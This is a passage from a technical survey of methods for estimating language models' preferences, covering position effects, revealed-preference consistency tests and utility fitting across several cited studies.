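- **Frame exogeneity:** the frame people see is unrelated to how they would choose, as when the researcher assigns frames at random.
- **Frame monotonicity:** the frame pulls everyone it affects in the same direction.
- **The consistency principle:** people who choose the same option in both frames prefer it.

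Without monotonicity, some people may always choose the second option. The calculation wrongly counts them as consistent, half preferring X and half preferring Y, which moves the result towards 50%, so the true share of consistent choosers who prefer X is at least 80%. The consistency principle is harder to relax. A model that mistakes standard deviation for a second return will make the same mistake in either order, and its wrong choice will look like a consistent preference.

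The method also does not identify what the other half prefer. X's share in the whole population could therefore be anywhere from 40%, if none of them prefer X, to 90%, if all of them do. Without monotonicity, the range widens to 30–100%.

Goldin and Reck applied their method to a company pension plan. Participation was 49.1% when employees had to sign up and 85.9% when the company enrolled them unless they objected. Under the four assumptions, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. Groups with more consistent employees tended to like the plan more, so the consistent employees were probably not typical. Goldin and Reck estimated that 75.0% of the whole workforce preferred to enrol, assuming that employees of the same age, sex, race and pay had the same preferences whether or not they followed the default. The estimate fell to 69.2% in a model where employees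 ignored the default only when they had enough to gain.

When X is chosen 90% of the time in first position and 40% in second, the log odds of choosing it are 2.20 and −0.41. The swap correction averages these to get 0.90, which corresponds to choosing X 71% of the time. Goldin and Reck's method gives 80% because it assumes that following the frame is all or nothing, while the logit treats the frame as an influence that a strong enough preference can outweigh. Both models fit the two rates exactly, so these rates alone can't be used to choose between them.

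The two explanations make different predictions for a pair with a clear favourite. If λΔV is 4, the logit with the same premium predicts that the model will choose X 99.5% of the time when it is in first place and 94% when it is in second, a difference of about 6 percentage points. If half of all answers follow the frame whatever the options are, the difference will still be 50 points. A study of position effects should therefore include easy choices as well as close ones.

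### What is a consistent chooser when there is only one model?

Goldin and Reck's consistent choosers are people who would each give the same answer in either frame. If all the data are repeated draws from one model, the 10% of answers that pick Y come from that same model with different random shocks, not from a minority that prefers Y.

Which draws count as consistent then depends on how the researcher pairs them. Suppose a model's choices follow the logit with the log odds from the example above, so that it chooses X 90% of the time when X is option A and 40% of the time when X is option B. If X and Y each keep their random shock when they swap places, the model chooses X twice in 40% of pairs, Y twice in 10%, and whichever option is labeled A in the other 50%. If each letter keeps its shock instead, as when a program reuses its random seed, the model chooses X twice in 30% of pairs and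 never chooses Y twice. It answers A twice in 60% of pairs and B twice in 10%. The model's choice rates are the same under both pairings, so the number of consistent draws is not a property of the model.

It makes more sense to treat the questions as the choosers. A researcher could write 100 pairs of safe and risky portfolios, show the model each pair in both orders at temperature zero, and call a question consistent if the model picks the same portfolio both times. The researcher can then observe consistency directly and no longer needs to assume monotonicity. If the model picks the safe portfolio in 80% of the consistent questions, that figure describes its choices where order does not decide them.

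The result may not carry over to the other questions. Ok and colleagues found that answers changed with the order mostly when the two leading options had similar probabilities. The questions with consistent answers are therefore likely to be the easy ones, and the 80% is weak evidence of how the model would choose when safety and return are closely balanced.

### Making the chooser more careful

Goldin and Reck propose using a "decision-quality instrument" to learn about the choosers who follow the frame. It is a factor that changes how easily the frame sways people without changing what they prefer. Their examples include time pressure and having to memorize a ten-digit number before choosing. The obvious candidate for a language model is the reasoning budget.

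Suppose that without reasoning, a model chooses the safe portfolio in 90% of questions when it comes first and in 40% when it comes second. With reasoning, the rates are 75% and 55%. The calculation for each condition gives:

| | Safe in both orders | Risky in both orders | Follows the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| With reasoning | 55% | 25% | 20% |

If reasoning never makes a consistent question inconsistent, it has made another 30% of all questions consistent. The model chooses the safe portfolio in half of these, compared with 80% of the questions that were consistent from the start. Its preferences on the remaining 20% of questions are unknown, so the safe portfolio's share across all questions lies between 55% and 75%. The original estimate of 80% therefore overstated the model's preference for safety.

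There is good evidence that reasoning meets the relevance condition. In Li and colleagues' tests on exam questions, adding five worked examples without reasoning raised the gap between Qwen3-1.7B's best and worst answer positions to 56.9 percentage points. When the examples included reasoning, the gap was 5.5 points. Exam questions also avoid the exclusion problem, because reasoning cannot change which answer is correct.

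In a preference study, reasoning may do more than reduce errors. A model that answers quickly might compare only the two returns, while one that reasons first might also consider inflation or how soon the saver will need the money. Goldin and Reck suggest testing for this in cases without a framing effect. A researcher could select questions where the order of the options doesn't affect the model's answer, either with or without reasoning. If reasoning changes the answers to these questions, it does something other than reduce position bias. It could be correcting another mistake, such as bad arithmetic, so the test can cast doubt on the exclusion condition without showing that the preference changed.

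### Rational inattention

Economists have a theory of why people might lean on position when thinking is costly. Under rational inattention, a chooser does not know exactly what the options are worth and has to pay for information about them. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, build on a version that Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay published in 2015. With two options, the chooser's log odds are

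log odds of A = λ(V_A − V_B) + log(w_A/w_B)

Here λ is one divided by the cost of information, so choices become more precise as that cost falls. The weight w_A is how often the chooser expects to take A, averaged over the situations that might come up, and w_B is the same for B. The last term plays the role of π, but here it results from the chooser's expectations.

Suppose a chooser expects the first option to be better by one unit of utility in 60% of questions and worse by one unit in the other 40%. The chooser's best strategy then has w_A = (0.6e^λ − 0.4)/(e^λ − 1), as long as this is below one. The position premium is 0.45 when λ is 3 and 0.93 when λ is 1. If λ falls below about 0.41, examining the options is no longer worth the effort, and the chooser always takes the first without looking at either. A chooser with clear preferences can therefore still rely entirely on position.

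Kristensen and Zhu study what researchers can learn from the choices of such a chooser. Their results are strongest when the chooser's expectations are correct and the researcher knows this. If the expectations are unknown and possibly wrong, the researcher can still recover parts of the payoffs, expectations and information cost, but only with exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that a variable affects one part of the model and not another. Similar restrictions help to separate preferences from mistaken beliefs in choices over time. Researchers can learn very little from options that people never choose.

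Kristensen and Zhu describe a related 2026 paper in which Wang assumes correct expectations and lets the cost of information approach zero. In that limit, choices follow an ordinary random utility model. The equivalent for a language model would be to increase the reasoning budget until the position effect disappears, then estimate preferences from the choices the model makes at that budget. The analogy is imperfect because a model that answers directly still processes the whole prompt. It fits better when the model decides how much to reason before answering.

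### When swapping hides a position effect

A position effect can easily pass for indifference when models answer questions about values. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas, such as whether to favour consistency or mercy. Each model answered every dilemma in Korean with a single letter, 20 times with the options in each order. Researchers usually summarize such data by combining the two orders and measuring how far the choice rates are from 50%. Won and colleagues' index is 0 if the model's answers to every dilemma split evenly and 1 if it always chooses the same side of each dilemma.

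In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 20 times in each order of the options, so it chose each side half the time and looked neutral. Won and colleagues call this position lock, and count a dilemma as locked if the most common letter is the same in both orders. Opus was locked on 11 of the 18 dilemmas. Its index was 0.17 on those and 0.62 on the other seven, so its overall index of 0.34 mixed moderate commitment with answers given regardless of content.

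The combined choice rate cannot distinguish these cases, however many answers the researcher collects. The separate rates for each order can, but 20 answers per order are too few when the model almost always picks the same letter. Opus's 40 Bs would be equally unsurprising if the letter B had an advantage of 5 and the preference gap were 0.4, or if the advantage were 8 and the gap 3. The researcher learns that the letter outweighed the preference, but almost nothing about which side the model prefers.

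Won and colleagues repeated the measurement on the three models that had looked most neutral, using different access settings. They first used the software people normally use to reach each model, then sent prompts directly to the developer's programming interface (API), and finally allowed reasoning.

| Model | Locked share: usual software | Locked share: direct API | Locked share: reasoning allowed | Index: usual software | Index: direct API | Index: reasoning allowed |
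|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.00 | – | 0.22 | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

These shares should be compared with the share expected by chance, because an indifferent model will sometimes favour the same letter in both orders. Won and colleagues calculate that this would happen in about 34% of dilemmas, or roughly six of the 18. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's 11 are clearly above that level, but Sonnet's nine could be due to chance. Opus's share is also close to the chance level with the direct API, and below it when reasoning is allowed.

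Most of the rise in the index came from changing the software, with reasoning off both before and after. Even when Won and colleagues allowed maximum reasoning, Opus used it for only 127 of its 720 answers, so the label "reasoning allowed" describes the setting better than what the model did. In a separate test of the newer Claude Opus 5, raising the effort setting increased the share of answers with reasoning from 0 to 21.8%. But the model was locked on at most one dilemma at every setting, so this test also gives little evidence about whether reasoning breaks a lock.

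### Why the reasoning condition does not give the true preference

Won and colleagues do not treat the answers with the least position lock as the model's real values. They argue that a model's choices depend on the conditions under which it makes them, so no way of asking is more authoritative than the others. The drop in position lock shows that the original low scores did not measure neutrality, but the higher scores could still be wrong.

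As an instrument, the access setting clearly affects errors, but it may also affect preferences. The individual dilemmas give some evidence on whether it does. If only position errors change, a fully locked dilemma should move from its combined choice rate of 50% towards the side the model prefers when the lock breaks, and dilemmas without a lock should stay on the same side of 50%. When Sonnet moved from the usual software to the direct API, its choice rates shifted by 17 percentage points on average, but none crossed from one side of 50% to the other, so position errors alone could explain the shifts.

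Opus's rates shifted by 31 points, and its majority answer changed on four dilemmas. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no position lock with either access method, yet its rates shifted by 22 points and its majority answer changed on two dilemmas. With 40 answers per dilemma, some rates near 50% will cross that line by chance. But Haiku's average shift is too large for position lock to explain, so the access method must have changed something else as well.

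One candidate is the system prompt, the standing instructions that software places before the user's question. When Won and colleagues added typical instructions for an AI agent to the direct API, Opus's choice rates shifted by 17 points on average and Sonnet's by 13. Without such instructions, Opus also refused to answer 74 of 720 times through the direct API, often on the grounds that a single letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation. It never refused through the usual software. A neutral answer option might have captured some of these refusals.

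Changing the prompt's language raises the same difficulty. Li and colleagues found that when the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoned step by step, the gap between the best and worst answer positions was 2.9 percentage points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, so language meets the relevance condition. But when Won and colleagues translated their dilemmas into English, the average choice rates of eight models shifted by 15 to 26 points, and each model changed sides on two to six dilemmas. Opus 4.8 also reasoned before answering more often in English (562 of 720 answers) than in Korean (150 of 717).

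If a model's preference differs between Korean and English, the difference may be real, since the model might answer as a different kind of person in each language. It could also come from a mistranslation or from the model reading one language less well. To learn more, researchers could combine instruments by applying the swap correction separately in each language and comparing the results. If the position effects differ but the corrected rankings agree, that supports the assumption that language changed only the errors. If the rankings disagree, at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but researchers cannot tell which from this comparison.

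### Restricting what the chooser may care about

The exclusion restrictions so far concern how the researcher presents the options. Another kind limits which facts about the options the chooser may care about for their own sake. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) uses such a restriction to separate preferences from mistaken predictions. Its main example is a judge who decides whether to release defendants before trial and wants to avoid both releasing those who would miss court and detaining those who would appear.

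Suppose a judge releases defendants from a group in which 30% fail to appear in court and detains others from a group in which at most 10% would. The judge may be mistaken about risk, or may prefer to treat the two groups differently for other reasons. Rambachan proves that if every characteristic of a defendant may affect the judge's preferences, almost any pattern of decisions is consistent with correct predictions. So the researcher has to assume that some characteristics, such as the defendant's record of missed court dates, matter only because they help to predict the outcome.

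The researcher also needs to estimate whether detained defendants would have appeared in court, since nobody observes this. Rambachan uses the nearly random assignment of judges in New York City to set limits on how risky these defendants could have been. Among defendants who are alike in every characteristic the judge may care about directly, no group the judge releases should be riskier than the upper limit for a group the judge detains. By this test, at least 20% of the city's judges made systematic prediction mistakes between 2008 and 2013.

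A similar test would be easier to run on a language model. Suppose a model reviews loan applications and the researcher knows the default rate for each kind of applicant. The researcher can see everything in the prompt, so no private conversation could explain a surprising decision. If the model approves applicants with a 30% default rate and rejects others with a 10% rate for the same loan, concern about repayment cannot explain its choices. Random sampling could also produce this pattern, and Rambachan's test does not account for that because it assumes the judge chooses randomly only when indifferent. The researcher should therefore test the model's most likely answer to each application.

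The conclusion still depends on what the model may care about. If the riskier applicants are nurses and the safer ones are gamblers, the model may value helping nurses. Rambachan suggests three ways to justify an exclusion restriction: following earlier research, appealing to legal or social rules about what should matter, and checking how the results change under different restrictions. Legal rules are a poor guide to what a language model values, since it might have a preference that the law forbids. Varying the restriction is more informative. A researcher could first assume that only repayment matters, then allow loan size to matter, then the applicant's occupation, and report at which step the apparent mistakes disappear.

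## Testing whether the choices could come from one preference

The methods so far assume that a model's choices come from a single preference. Researchers can test part of this assumption by collecting many choices and checking whether one utility function could have produced them all. Economists have an exact test for choices from budgets, where the chooser divides a fixed sum between goods. For choices between two options at a time, they look for cycles.

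### Contradictions between budgets

Suppose a model has 120 points to spend on two goods, A and B, in each of two rounds. In round 1, a unit of A costs 1 point and a unit of B costs 2, and the model buys 20 units of A and 50 of B. In round 2, a unit of A costs 2 points and a unit of B costs 1, and the model buys 44 units of A and 32 of B.

| Bundle | Cost in round 1 | Cost in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
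| 20 A and 50 B (chosen in round 1) | 120 | 90 |
| 44 A and 32 B (chosen in round 2) | 108 | 120 |

In round 1, the model chose the first bundle when it could have bought the second and kept 12 points. If more of each good is always better, it must prefer the first bundle. But in round 2 it chose the second bundle when it could have bought the first and kept 30 points, so it must also prefer the second, and no utility function can rank each bundle above the other.

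The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to any number of rounds. In round t, the model buys bundle x_t at prices p_t. The bundle it buys in round s, x_s, would cost p_t·x_s at those prices. Buying x_t reveals a preference for it over x_s if p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t, and a strict preference if x_s is cheaper. The choices violate GARP if a chain of such preferences leads from x_t to x_s but x_t was cheaper than x_s in round s.

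Afriat's theorem shows that this test is complete. As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out, the following statements are equivalent:

- The choices satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers u_t and positive numbers κ_t such that u_s ≤ u_t + κ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of rounds.
- Some continuous, concave utility function that rises with the amount of each good explains every choice.

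Here u_t is the utility of the bundle bought in round t, and κ_t is the value of an extra point in that round. If the choices satisfy GARP, no other test of the same data can reject utility maximization.

Choices can pass this test and still reveal very little about a model's preferences. Suppose another model buys 60 A and 30 B in round 1, then 30 A and 60 B in round 2. Each bundle would have cost 150 points in the other round, more than the model had to spend, so GARP holds. If both κ's equal 1, the inequalities require only that u_1 and u_2 differ by no more than 30. The first bundle's utility could be 20 units above the second's or 20 units below it, so the choices do not identify which bundle the model prefers.

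### Measuring the size of a violation

A GARP test gives the same result for a tiny contradiction as for a large one, so researchers usually report Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) as well. To calculate it, they count a choice as revealing a preference only over bundles that cost at most a fraction e of what the model spent. The CCEI is the highest e, up to 1, below which no contradictions remain. In the first example, round 1 reveals a preference only if 120e is at least 108, which means e is at least 0.9, and round 2 does only if e is at least 0.75. The contradiction requires both preferences, so it disappears when e is below 0.9, and the CCEI is 0.9. This means a utility function can explain the choices if we allow the model to waste about 10% of its budget.

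The index has a known defect: it can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP, if a bundle costs exactly as much as the budget. Suppose the model had bought 40 units of each good in round 2. That bundle would have cost exactly 120 points in round 1, so choosing 20 A and 50 B in that round reveals a weak preference for 20 A and 50 B over the 40–40 bundle. Round 2 reveals a strict preference for the 40–40 bundle, so GARP fails. But even the slightest reduction in e makes the 40–40 bundle unaffordable in round 1 and removes the contradiction, so the CCEI is 1.

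This could easily happen with a language model, because equal amounts of each good are an obvious answer, and two budgets with swapped prices always cross at equal amounts. Andrews proves that the problem has probability zero if the researcher draws prices independently from continuous distributions, the model spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on the current prices and income. The last condition may not hold if the model's earlier answers are in its context. Money pump indices, which measure how much money a trader could extract from the inconsistent choices, avoid the problem but can jump when a choice changes slightly.

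Even a model with a stable preference can fail GARP if it makes small errors. Suppose its preferred choice is to spend 50 of its 100 points on each good, but the amount it actually spends varies randomly around 50 with a standard deviation of 5 points. One good costs 1 point and the other 1.1, and the prices swap in the second round. The model's choices violate GARP if it spends less than 47.6 points on the cheaper good both times, which happens in about 10% of cases. A test with 25 budgets has 300 pairs of rounds, so there are many chances for a violation. But the violations are small. If the model spends 45 points on the cheaper good both times, its CCEI is 0.995.

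### How often random choices would pass

A high score is informative only if a chooser without a stable preference would probably score lower. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) defines a test's power as the probability that it rejects a chooser who does not fit the theory. Power therefore depends on how that chooser is assumed to choose. Stephen Bronars introduced a common benchmark in 1987, a chooser who picks a random point on each budget line.

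In the two-round example, a random chooser violates GARP only by buying more than 40 units of B in round 1 and more than 40 units of A in round 2. Each has a probability of one in three, so the random chooser passes eight times in nine. More rounds make the test much harder to pass. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation of random choices from 25 budgets with two goods, in which 99.9% of the choosers violated GARP.

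Adding goods makes the test easier to pass. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two budgets in which 82% of all possible choices satisfy GARP with two goods and about 95% with three. They prove that, for a fixed number of budgets, this share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, if relative prices stay bounded and keep varying.

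Any cycle must include a bundle that was affordable in another round even though prices in that round were higher on average. The chooser must therefore have spent heavily on goods that happened to be cheap in that other round. Random spending often does this when there are two goods, but with 20 goods it is usually spread too evenly to create a cycle.

The effect is large at realistic prices. In simulations based on supermarket data, more than 90% of random choosers passed a test with 10 budgets and nine goods. With 50 budgets, 95% passed once there were 20 goods. Andrews suggests that GARP may be more demanding in richer settings than in the usual two-good tests, since researchers can easily collect more data from language models than from people. Crawford and Tian's result means that the extra data must come from more budgets, because adding only goods would weaken the test.

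Researchers can also recover power by assuming that a model values each group of goods separately. With 24 goods and 10 budgets, nearly every random chooser passes GARP. If the choices must also satisfy GARP within each of six groups of four goods, at most 7% of random choosers pass. But a model that fails this stricter test may still have a stable preference if it doesn't value each group separately.

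### Budget tests of language models

Chen and colleagues ran the first such test on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods at random prices. The task had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: two payoffs that depended on chance, payments now or in a month, money for itself or another person, and meat or tomatoes. They repeated each version 100 times at temperature zero and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. The table shows average CCEI scores.

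| Chooser and format | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, standard wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| People, standard wording | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, prices stated the other way round | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, choice from 11 listed bundles | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

With the standard wording, which stated prices as "1 point = X units", between 81 and 95 of GPT-3.5's 100 runs in each version contained no violation. Changing the wording to "Y points = 1 unit" lowered every score, even though the available bundles stayed the same. People's scores also fell, but by less. Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 made no significant difference.

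GPT-3.5's high scores may reflect a simple rule. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function with two parameters, a weight on one good and a curvature for how readily the chooser switches to the cheaper good. For GPT-3.5, the weight was between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four versions, and the curvature was between 0.47 and 0.52. For people, the curvature ranged from 0.33 for sharing to 0.98 for payments over time.

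A chooser that divides its points in proportion to the exchange rates in the prompt would produce a weight and curvature of exactly 0.5. If one point buys three units of A or one unit of B, this chooser spends 75 points on A and 25 on B, whether the goods are tomatoes or future payments. Its choices satisfy GARP perfectly. GPT-3.5 may have followed this rule, which would explain why it treated such different goods so similarly, but the estimates do not prove that it did.

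Under the reversed wording, the same rule of dividing points in proportion to the numbers shown would mean buying equal amounts of both goods at any prices. In Chen and colleagues' data, the correlation between relative amounts and relative prices in the risk task was −0.98 under the standard wording and −0.05 under the reversed one. Equal amounts would still satisfy GARP, however, so the model's choices must also have become less regular for its GARP scores to fall.

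Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 on both tasks. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B scored between 0.953 and 0.994 when they answered one round at a time with their earlier answers in view. When they answered all 25 rounds in one reply, Llama's score for sharing fell from 0.968 to 0.756 and Qwen's score for risk fell from 0.980 to 0.739. Choosing from listed bundles also lowered the small models' scores but had no significant effect on the larger models' scores. The sensitivity to format that Chen and colleagues found therefore does not occur in all language models.

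Personas did not significantly change any of these consistency scores. In separate games about sharing, cooperation and risk, however, they changed the models' decisions in 36% of comparisons. A model could be equally consistent as a banker and as a nurse while having different preferences in each role. The result on consistency may not generalize. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which personas such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced consistency.

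*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) adapted the budget test to moral questions. Models rated their agreement with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, on a scale from 0 to 5. In each of 161 rounds, a linear constraint limited which combinations of ratings they could give, much as a budget limits purchases. More agreement is not always better, so some of the constraint's coefficients, which correspond to prices in a budget, were negative. This let a model raise two ratings together.

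Because models often make mistakes in arithmetic, Seror listed 100 random combinations that met the constraint and asked each model to pick one. A model with a stable preference could therefore violate GARP because its favourite combination was not on the list, so Seror compared each model with simulated choosers who picked at random from the same lists, rather than requiring a perfect score.

Seven of the 39 models scored higher than 95% of these random choosers. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would be expected to score that high, and the probability of seven or more doing so would be less than 1%. Some models were therefore more consistent than chance, but the test does not show which. The remaining 32 may lack a stable preference, or the lists may have made one too hard to detect.

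For the seven models that passed, Seror's estimates of the ideal ratings ranged from 2.2 to 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. A model with moderate moral views would give such ratings, but so would one that tends to choose middle answers whatever the question.

### Cycles in pairwise choices

Many studies of language models use forced choices between two outcomes that have no prices. The main test for such choices is transitivity, one of Buchanan and Foster's six consistency checks. Since choices are noisy, researchers apply transitivity to choice probabilities. Suppose the model chooses x over y and y over z, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to choose x over z at least half the time too. The moderate version requires this rate to be at least the lower of the other two rates, and the strong version requires it to be at least the higher.

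The logit satisfies all three because log odds add up. If a model chooses x over y 60% of the time and y over z 60% of the time, it should choose x over z about 69% of the time.

With only one answer per pair, even this transitive model will often appear to have circular preferences. It chooses x over y, y over z and z over x with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31, or about 11%. The opposite cycle is about as likely, so the choices will be circular about 22% of the time. A chooser who tosses a coin for every pair produces cycles 25% of the time. A cycle count therefore means little until the researcher works out how many cycles a noisy chooser with a single ranking would produce.

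Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, made this comparison for films. They asked eight language models which of two films they preferred, and each model made 20,000 comparisons from a list of 200 films. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which is a binary logit with one strength for each film. Simulations from the fitted strengths, using the same comparisons, produced cycles in 16.1 to 19.9% of triples, compared with 3.8 to 12.7% in the language models' actual choices.

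The models were thus more consistent than the fitted logit predicts. One likely reason is that the logit treats every answer as a new random draw, whereas Jee and Shaw ran the models at temperature zero. When they repeated questions, each model gave its most common answer 96 to 100% of the time on average. The low cycle rates give no evidence against a single ranking for each model, but they do not show that the models respond to the films themselves, because a model that recalled critics' scores and always chose the film with the higher score would also produce no cycles.

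The ranking also depended on the question. Asking which film the model preferred, liked more or found closer to its taste gave similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. When Jee and Shaw asked which film it would recommend to a general audience, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the others. The difference need not be an error, because recommending a film to a general audience involves considering other people's tastes.

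### Fitting one utility function to 500 outcomes

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. An algorithm selected which pairs to ask about next, favouring those likely to be most informative.

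They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a random utility model whose shocks follow a normal distribution. Each outcome x has an average utility μ_x and its own noise variance σ_x². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x is better by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model chooses x 76% of the time. If y's standard deviation is 3, perhaps because its description is vague, the rate falls to 62%. The binary logit with a single precision cannot represent this difference between clear and vague outcomes.

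Mazeika and colleagues cited several trends to support their claim that coherence grows with capability. Larger models chose more decisively and gave more consistent answers when the options changed places. The probability of a cycle among three random outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately as models grew. On questions with free-form answers, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

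Larger models may produce fewer cycles because they answer with less noise, so the fall in cycles does not by itself show that their values are better ordered. In the earlier logit example, a model chose x over y 60% of the time and y over z 60% of the time, and it produced cycles in 22% of triples. Tripling its precision λ lowers the cycle rate to about 10%, and multiplying λ by ten lowers it to 0.06%, without changing the ranking or the utilities.

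Larger models' choices may also be easier to predict simply because those models choose more decisively. To show that the underlying preference order also improves with scale, researchers would have to compare each model's cycle rate with the rate in simulations at that model's own noise level, as Jee and Shaw did.

### The ladder test

A set of choices can fit one utility function well and still conflict with choices about slightly different outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues designed their test of improved outcomes to find such conflicts. If A+ is an improved version of outcome A, a model that chooses A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+ has a circular preference.

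The test started with statements used in *Utility Engineering*. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each one into a ladder of seven versions, with the original in the middle. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the versions were in a clear order, which left 100 ladders. The tested models compared every version with the same 30 outside statements, answering each pair 20 times, ten in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the seven versions in one ladder beat a single outside statement. A curve is monotone if the win rate never falls from one version to the next. The table gives the share of monotone curves and the share with a statistically significant upward trend.

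| Model | Monotone, no reasoning | Monotone, with reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Mini scored higher than the larger standard model, both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues count this against the claim that coherence grows with scale. Reasoning raised the monotone share for all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered it for GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

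Some of the monotone curves may be flat. If a model always chooses the outside statement, its win rate is zero at all seven steps, and the curve counts as monotone even though the improvements had no effect on its choices. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest monotone share, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves had a significant upward trend, so at least 22% were monotone without a detectable trend. In the GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the monotone share but lowered the share with a trend, so flatter curves could explain part of the apparent gain in coherence.

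### How much of the ladder result could be noise?

Sampling noise can greatly lower the monotone share. Suppose a model has a stable preference and its true win rates at the seven steps are 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 and 90%. If its 20 answers at each step are independent draws, the observed curve will be monotone only 42% of the time. That percentage is almost exactly GPT-5.4's score without reasoning.

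However, Ajayi and colleagues used temperature zero and report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. Noise at temperature zero matters most if it affects every answer. Suppose a model should lose at the first three steps and win at the other four, but each answer has a 4% chance of flipping. Only about 8% of its curves will be monotone, because a single flipped answer can create a dip. In Jee and Shaw's film study, though, most of the answers that varied were comparisons between closely ranked films. If only two neighbouring steps vary, with true win rates of 40% and 60%, about 93% of curves will be monotone.

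With 20 answers per pair, the score could therefore be very low or high, depending on where the noise falls. To estimate the effect of noise, researchers could fit the closest rising curve to each set of win rates, simulate answers with the variation seen in repeated questions, and count how many simulated curves are monotone. Ajayi and colleagues fitted such curves, which matched the data well, with an average R² of 0.88 for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. They did not use the curves to estimate how many dips noise would cause.

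Direct comparisons between steps give some evidence that noise is not the whole explanation. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 chose the better of two steps on the same ladder 99% of the time. Even if all its mistakes involved neighbouring steps, it would choose correctly between neighbours about 96% of the time. A logit with evenly spaced steps and the same precision in every comparison would then predict that about 97% of the curves against outside statements are monotone, but only 41% were.

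One ranking with equal noise everywhere therefore cannot explain both results. The model's choices may be noisier when it compares unrelated outcomes, such as religious freedom and a medical discovery, than when it compares two versions of the same outcome. It may also respond to the wording of individual steps. Using several paraphrases of each step would reduce that effect, but repeating the same sentence 20 times would not. Or the model may have no single ranking that covers all the topics.

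Ajayi and colleagues give a different argument against noise. They would expect noise to affect all topics equally, but with reasoning, the average monotone share was 39% for ladders about personal freedom and 89% for those about life and species. In a random utility model, however, noise has the largest effect on close choices, so the scores could differ between topics simply because some ladders are closer in value to the outside statements.

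### Choosers the tests cannot tell apart

The next table shows how four simple choosers would perform. The budget test has 25 rounds and two goods, and A is always the first good. The cycle test uses one answer per pair with the options in random order, and the ladder test combines 20 answers per pair, ten in each order.

| Chooser | Budget test | Triples with a cycle | Monotone ladder curves |
|---|---|---|---|
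| Answers at random | Fails 99.9% of the time | 25% | 0.2% |
| Always takes the first option | Always passes | 25% | 100% |
| Follows a fixed rule, such as spending equally or choosing the film with the higher rating | Always passes | None | 100%, if the rule never favours a lower step |
| Has one ranking but chooses with noise | Can fail, usually with a CCEI near 1 | 22% in the three-option example | 42% in the example with gradually rising win rates |

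The second chooser passes the budget test because someone who valued only the first good would also spend everything on it. If the researcher randomized which good comes first, the same habit would soon produce contradictions. The ladder test does vary the order, but combining the answers gives this chooser a win rate of 50% at every step. This hides the habit, just as combined choice rates hid position lock in the dilemmas about values.

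Varying the order of the options does not identify the third chooser, because its rule depends on their content. If a model always chooses the film with the higher critics' score, the ranking by score determines its choices and is therefore its preference in the economic sense. More comparisons with the same wording cannot show whether the model would use the same ranking to choose a film for a particular user.

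## Estimating a utility function from logits or repeated choices

A consistency test can show that one ranking could lie behind a model's choices, but not how much return the model would give up to avoid risk. For that, researchers estimate a utility function. Buchanan and Foster did so for twelve models that chose between pairs of portfolios. They write the value of a portfolio as

V = μ − bR, with R = σ² + μ²

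Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percentage points. R is the average squared return, and b is the risk weight. The model is risk-averse if b is positive, and its utility depends only on expected return if b = 0.

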